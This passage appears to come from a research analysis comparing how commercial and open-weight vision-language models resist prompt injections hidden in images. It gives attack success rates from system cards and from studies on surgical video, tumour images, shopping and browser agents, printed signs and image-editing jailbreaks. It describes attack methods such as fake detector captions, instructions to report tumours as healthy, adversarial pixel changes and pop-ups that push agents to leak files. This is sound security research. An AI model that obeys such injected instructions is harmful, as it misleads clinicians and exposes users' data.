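| Protection | Finished commercial product | Commercial model through an API | Downloaded open-weight model |
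|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning and classifying text in images | Varies, and vendors disclose little | The host may run filters, and the developer can add others | The operator adds it |
| Warning in the system prompt | The vendor writes it | The developer writes it | The operator writes it |
| Limits on tools | The vendor sets the defaults | The developer sets them | The operator sets them |
| Confirmation by the user | The vendor sets the defaults | The developer builds it | The operator builds it |

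In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, whose system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. The result doesn't cover injections, but it shows that customers of one vendor can get different protection from the same weights. NeuralTrust, a security company, notes that Anthropic advises developers who use the API to add comparable safeguards themselves. These developers are in much the same position as someone running an open-weight model.

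A finished product doesn't guarantee protection either. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Willison quotes Brave's security team, which found such injections in Perplexity's Comet and other AI browsers and calls the problem "systemic" for these browsers.

Someone who runs an open-weight model inside existing agent software gets whatever safeguards that software provides, but not secrecy. If the model and the filter are both public, an attacker can run the same combination on their own computer and search for an image that passes the filter and makes the model follow the hidden instructions, without sending the operator any queries.

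### Developers' figures with and without safeguards

Outsiders can't switch off all of a vendor's safeguards, but vendors can, and some publish the results. When Anthropic launched a new version of its Claude browser extension, it compared that version with the original one and with the model alone. An automatic attacker combined several known injection techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic gives these success rates, each based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts:

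| Model | Model only | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards stopped between 5% and 22% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the improved ones stopped at least 80%. Safeguards mattered more here than the choice of model. Haiku 4.5 with the improved safeguards was less susceptible than Opus 4.5 with none, even though Opus 4.5 is the most resistant of the four models without safeguards.

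Comparing products can exaggerate the difference between their models. Suppose an open-weight model without safeguards scored 10% in the same test. The gap between it and Opus 4.5 in the finished extension would be 8.6 points, of which 6.6 would come from the extension and 2.0 from the model. These figures cover all the attacker's techniques together, so the split might differ for instructions in screenshots alone.

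The rates are also for single attempts. At 1.4% per attempt, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once, though attempts on the same environment are correlated, which lowers that chance.

VentureBeat reports that, in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an agent operating a graphical interface gave in to 17.8% of single attempts without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The safeguards therefore reduced a persistent attacker's success rate by only about a quarter. The two rates equal 11/14 and 8/14, so the test may have had as few as 14 scenarios, in which case the safeguards made the difference in three. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards.

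Opus 5, released in July, did far better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on its browser agent in 129 scenarios, though the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%. The article presents this as a result for Anthropic's own software, so we can't attribute it to the model's weights alone. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

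OpenAI's figures are harder to use for this purpose. Its system card for GPT-5.6 shows low failure rates for injections typed into the chat and higher ones for attacks through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI also credits new training techniques with making GPT-6 Astra more resistant to jailbreaks, but this is weak evidence about its resistance to injections.

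One comparison separates the effect of an OpenAI model from that of a safeguard, though it counts any unintended behaviour during computer use, not just obedience to an attacker. Tenten gives rates of 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.4% for Astra without Auto-Review, an automatic check on the agent's actions, and 4.3% and 1.8% with it. The check removed four fifths of Sol's failures and a quarter of Astra's. Astra, the newer model, did better without the check than Sol did with it, the reverse of what Anthropic found when it compared Haiku and Opus in the browser.

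## Results in medicine, shopping and computer use, and the spread within each group

In Tenten's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved nine times as often as GPT-6 Astra when neither had Auto-Review, although OpenAI makes both. If commercial models differ from each other as much as they differ from open-weight ones, a model's group is a poor guide to how it will treat an instruction in an image. Tests in hospitals, shops, web browsers and robot navigation can be used to check this, but their definitions of success differ too much for their rates to be averaged.

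### Surgical video

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high) and one open-weight model (Qwen2.5-VL-32B) on 100 short clips of keyhole operations and colonoscopies. The tasks included judging whether a clip showed bleeding, a polyp or a needle left in the patient. The attack added a caption in the top corner that looked like an automatic detector's readout and gave the wrong answer. Each model processed every clip three times per condition.

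The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack cost. The last column is for a false statement typed into the question.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | First frame only | Last frame only | First half | Whole clip | Typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 13 | 17 | 45 | 52 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 9 | 7 | 26 | 30 | 35 |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21 | 26 | 35 | 41 | 44 |
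| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 70% | 31 | 11 | 44 | 54 | 49 |
| **Qwen minus commercial mean** | | +17 | −6 | +9 | +13 | +7 |

With the caption on screen throughout, Qwen lost 13 points more than the average commercial model. But the two Gemini versions were 22 points apart, a larger gap than the one between Qwen and the commercial average. When the caption appeared only in the last frame, Qwen did better than the commercial average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Qwen gives more weight to early frames. Another possibility is that the software samples the frames and sometimes leaves out the last one.

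They also looked more closely at ten clips with visible bleeding, where the caption denied it. Qwen was right in 42% of cases, and the commercial models averaged 61%. Two changes removed this difference. With red text a fifth of the usual size, Qwen was right in 88% of cases and the commercial models in 81%. When the question instead asked the models to assess colour, flow, source and quantity before deciding, Qwen rose to 67% and the commercial average stayed at 61%, although o4-mini-high fell from 50% to 37% and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 57% to 70%. Ten clips are too few to rank the models, but the results are a reason not to read much into the 13 points.

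The models' intermediate answers about flow and quantity also became less accurate under attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the caption disrupts the models' perception as well as their final decision. That may be right, but accuracy could also fall if the models relied on the caption and wrote observations to match it.

The caption contains a false report but no command. A model that never followed instructions in images could still be misled by what looks like a reading from another instrument, so training on ranked instructions might not help. All four models also ran through their official services. Qwen's service withheld 7% of the model's answers, which the researchers left out of the accuracy figures, so even the open-weight result describes a service rather than the weights alone.

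### Cancer images

Two of the same researchers also worked on an earlier study of still images, *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025). It tested the 2024 generation of models on 18 images of confirmed tumours, including scans, tissue slides and photographs of skin. The user asked the model to describe the image, and the injected instruction was to report that the organ looked healthy. The instruction was in the typed prompt, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it, and the rates below combine all three.

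| Model | Tumours missed without attack | Tumours missed with attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The success rate measures the extra tumours missed because of the attack, which matters because a model can miss up to 41% without one. Reka Core missed the most tumours under attack, but GPT-4o was the most susceptible by this measure.

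All four models are commercial, and their rates span 34 points. Clusmann and colleagues could not include an open-weight model for comparison because Llama 3.1, which they considered the best one available, did not accept images. They also had to leave out Gemini 1.5 because its guardrails blocked radiology images.

Among the commercial models, writing the hidden instructions in low-contrast text reduced the share of tumours missed from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5, but made little difference for GPT-4o and Reka Core. A prompt asking for ethical behaviour reduced successful injections on Claude 3.5 from 64.8% to 27.8% and had no significant effect on the other three.

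### The same attacks on two open-weight shopping agents

*Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models* (Paredes La Torre, 2026) compared two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each model controlled a browser in an imitation online shop, where a user had asked it to buy an item such as a sweater. The attacker could change each pixel value in one product photograph by up to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The photograph contained no written instruction.

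Two of the attacks, BIM and PGD, used the target model's weights and differ mainly in whether the search starts from the clean photograph or from random noise. The third attack optimised the photograph on four versions of CLIP. Each attack had 630 trials per model.

| Attack | LLaVA: reported success | Qwen: reported success | LLaVA: extra errors | Qwen: extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 52.6% | 6.5% | 42.8 points | 4.8 points |
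| PGD | 53.8% | 7.7% | 44.0 points | 6.0 points |
| CLIP | 66.9% | 15.5% | 57.1 points | 13.8 points |

The last two columns correct the reported rates. Paredes La Torre defines success as buying the product the attacker wanted, but calculates each rate as 100% minus the share of correct purchases. The rates therefore include mistakes the models make without any attack, when LLaVA bought the wrong product in 9.8% of trials and Qwen in 1.7%. The CLIP attack, the most effective of the three, only pushes the photograph away from its original meaning and doesn't aim at any particular product. The experiment therefore seems to measure how easily an attacker can confuse the agent, which is a weaker result than making it follow an instruction.

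Even after the correction, the two models are 38 to 43 points apart. Neither openness nor size can explain the gap, because anyone can download either model and both have about 7 billion parameters. Paredes La Torre attributes it to architecture, but the models also differ in age and training. A more specific explanation for the CLIP attack is that LLaVA-1.5, unlike Qwen2.5-VL, uses one of the four CLIP models as its vision encoder, so the attacker had in effect optimised the photograph on part of the target.

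The choice of open-weight model could therefore decide how it compares with a commercial one. If the CLIP attack raised a commercial model's error rate by 30 points, the susceptibility gap would be +27 points in a comparison with LLaVA and −16 in one with Qwen. Many of the older comparisons used LLaVA-1.5 or its contemporaries.

Qwen's results also show that having a model's weights doesn't guarantee a successful attack. But BIM and PGD are simple methods, and the browser rendered each altered photograph into a screenshot before the model received it, which may have disrupted some of the alterations. A more careful attacker might do much better.

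### Browser and computer-use agents

VPI-Bench, the set of imitation websites by Cao and colleagues, tests how agents respond to instructions written in pop-ups, chat messages and emails. Typical attacks are meant to make an agent leak a private file, delete data or send a message. Six models ran in the same open-source browser agent on 87 of the cases. The table shows how often each model finished the attacker's task, as judged by a majority of three language models.

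| Model | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 87.7% | 84.2% | 49.1% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open-weight) | 73.7% | 86.0% | 87.7% | 53.3% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open-weight) | 79.0% | 75.4% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 41.7% |
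| **Gap, finished attacks (points)** | −19 | −7 | +4 | +5 | −8 |
| **Gap, started attacks (points)** | 0 | −1 | +3 | +7 | +3 |

On the imitation of Amazon, all six models started the attacker's task every time, but the open-weight models finished it less often, which makes them look safer by 19 points. With email, the open-weight models started slightly more attacks and finished fewer. The negative gaps in both cases come from weaker execution rather than better resistance.

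Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the most susceptible model on Amazon and by far the least susceptible on Messenger. The commercial models' rates on Messenger differ by as much as 60 percentage points, but that test had only about ten cases, so each case changes a model's rate by about ten points.

These results may be weak evidence about instructions hidden in images, because the injected text was also in each page's HTML, which the browser agent reads. DeepSeek-V3 doesn't accept images, so its 70% on Messenger must come from typed text.

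The other 219 cases ran in Anthropic's computer-use agent, which works from screenshots, and tested only two models, both commercial and both from Anthropic. The newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was less resistant than Sonnet 3.5 on three of the five platforms. It completed 31.7% of attacks on Amazon, 36.7% on Booking and 16.7% on the BBC site, while Sonnet 3.5 completed 4.4%, 12.2% and none. Sonnet 3.5 explicitly identified the attack in about two thirds of cases on Booking and the BBC site. On Messenger and email, Sonnet 3.7 was more resistant, completing 46.2% and 37.2% of attacks, compared with 51.3% and 44.9% for Sonnet 3.5.

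Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's training and extra defences for the computer-use agent's lower rates. Sonnet 3.7's rate on Amazon fell from 100% in the browser agent to 31.7% in the computer-use agent, but its rate on Messenger rose from 16.7% to 46.2%. The two agents faced different test cases and received the pages in different forms, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the defences. Adding a defensive system prompt lowered some rates and raised others, whereas such prompts worked much better on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 in *Repeat-After-Me*.

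The user's request can matter more than the choice of model. Gemini 2.5 Pro started the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in 16.7% when the user asked it to summarize them.

### Instructions on paper bags and posters

In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (2026), Ling, Hu and colleagues printed instructions on ordinary objects within a camera's view. The attacker addressed the instructions to the system by its name, "Nova", but did not know what the user would ask. The models answered questions about a scene, planned tasks and chose directions in simulators of a city and of indoor rooms. An attack succeeded if the attacker's target word appeared anywhere in the answer.

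The table averages each model's six results, one for each task in each simulator.

| Model | Group | Mean success | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1 Pro (002) | Commercial | 98% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 1 Flash | Commercial | 96% | 88–98% |
| Gemini 1 Pro (latest) | Commercial | 95% | 80–98% |
| GPT-4o | Commercial | 93% | 88–98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Commercial | 91% | 72–98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Commercial | 79% | 56–98% |
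| GPT-4o mini | Commercial | 79% | 20–96% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Open-weight | 75% | 64–92% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Open-weight | 63% | 44–79% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Commercial | 28% | 16–35% |

The commercial mean is 82% and the open-weight mean is 69%, 13 points lower. The commercial models alone span 70 points, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is far below both Llamas. If the labels had nothing to do with susceptibility, labeling two of the ten models "open-weight" at random would give a mean this low or lower for 10 of the 45 possible pairs.

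Ling and colleagues suspect that Haiku reads text in images badly. They didn't measure this, but their test of text size supports reading ability as an explanation for the Llama results. When the printed object filled 13% of the picture in the city simulator, the attack worked on Llama 3.2 90B in 91% of cases and on five commercial models in 90% on average. When it filled 5%, the rates were 8% and 37%. Llama's rate therefore went from about 1 point above the commercial average to 29 points below it. At the smaller size, the commercial models ranged from zero for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 84% for GPT-4o.

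The language of the instruction also affected models from the same vendor differently. An instruction printed in Chinese worked on GPT-4o in 88% of cases and on GPT-4 Turbo in 19%, although the English version worked on both at least 95% of the time.

On a real camera-equipped vehicle, the attack succeeded in 92% to 98% of navigation trials on five commercial models and in 80% on Llama 3.2 90B. The 16-point gap is larger than the 6-point range among the commercial models, but it is based on a single open-weight model. The criterion for success is also lenient, because an answer that only reported what the sign said would count as obeying it.

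### Image editors, a different kind of model

Image-editing models return a picture instead of text or a tool call. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (Hou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,054 pictures in which arrows, outlines and written words marked forbidden edits, such as falsifying a document. This is a jailbreak test, so it doesn't directly measure resistance to injections by third parties.

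The first rate in the table is the share of requests that got past any safeguard. The second is the share that produced a valid edit which the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for harm.

| Model | Group | Got past safeguards | Valid and seriously harmful edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | Commercial | 70.3% | 52.0% |
| Nano Banana Pro | Commercial | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Seedream 4.5 | Commercial | 94.1% | 83.8% |
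| Qwen-Image-Edit, online service | Open-weight | 97.5% | 73.8% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, run locally | Open-weight | 100% | 90.3% |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | Open-weight | 100% | 84.6% |
| BAGEL | Open-weight | 100% | 70.6% |

Hou and colleagues ran these models without any safeguard, so the 100% rates follow from the set-up. The second rate is more informative. It averages 69% for the commercial models and 82% for the three open-weight models run locally, so the commercial systems suppressed forbidden edits more often. The groups still overlap, since BAGEL, which had no safeguard, matched Nano Banana Pro exactly, though it may have failed to understand some of the drawn instructions.

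Hou and colleagues count the online version of Qwen-Image-Edit as commercial, though the model's weights are public. The online version's rate of seriously harmful edits was 16.5 percentage points lower than the local copy's, but it blocked only 2.5% of requests. The service must therefore have produced milder or invalid edits in many cases, for reasons outsiders can't see.

They also added a step to the local copy in which the model judges whether an edit would be safe before making it. This reduced the share of requests that got through to 66.9%, below every commercial system, and the share of seriously harmful edits to 61.7%, below all but GPT Image 1.5.

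Putting the request into the picture helped the attacker here. On a fifth of the pictures, GPT Image 1.5 let through 46.8% of typed requests and 71.7% of drawn ones, and Nano Banana Pro let through 48.8% and 84.4%. In Cisco's test of models that answer in text, GPT-4o and Claude were more cautious when a request moved into an image, so safety results for one kind of model evidently don't apply to the other.

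### How much the label explains

Ranges are easy to compare with gaps but slightly misleading, because a range tends to grow as researchers test more models. A better measure is the share of the variation between models that goes with the group label:

share = Σ n_g (m_g − m)² ÷ Σ (r_i − m)²

Here r_i is the rate of model i, m is the mean over all models, m_g is the mean of group g and n_g is the number of models in that group. The share is 100% if models differ only between groups and zero if the two group means are equal. Even labels assigned at random to n models would give an average share of 1/(n − 1), which is 11% for ten models and 33% for four.

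The table applies this to the four tests that include both groups. The surgical row shows the accuracy lost when the caption stays on screen throughout. The browser row is an average that weights the five sites equally. The image-editing row is based on seriously harmful edits and counts Qwen-Image-Edit once, using the local run.

| Test | Commercial range | Open-weight range | Gap (points) | Share explained by the label | Average for random labels |
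|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical video | 30–52 | one model, 54 | +13 | 34% | 33% |
| Browser agents | 64–81% | 66–70% | −5 | 16% | 20% |
| Printed instructions | 28–98% | 63–75% | −13 | 7% | 11% |
| Image editing (jailbreak) | 52–84% | 71–90% | +13 | 26% | 20% |

In all four tests, the commercial models differ from each other by more than the open and commercial averages do, and grouping models as open or commercial explains about as much of the variation as grouping them at random would. Which group is more susceptible on average also changes from test to test. So these results give no reason to expect public weights to make a model more or less susceptible.

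In two tests from earlier sections, however, the open or commercial label explains most of the variation between models. It explains about 62% in Chen and colleagues' adaptive tool-call test, despite a 38-point range among the commercial models, and about 83% in Cisco's jailbreak test if Mistral Large 3 is counted as open-weight. Neither test has enough models to rule out chance. But Chen and colleagues tested newer models than the surgical, browser and printed-instruction studies did, and their attack adapted to each model and had to produce an exact tool call. A real difference between the groups could have appeared only recently or show up only under an attack that strong.
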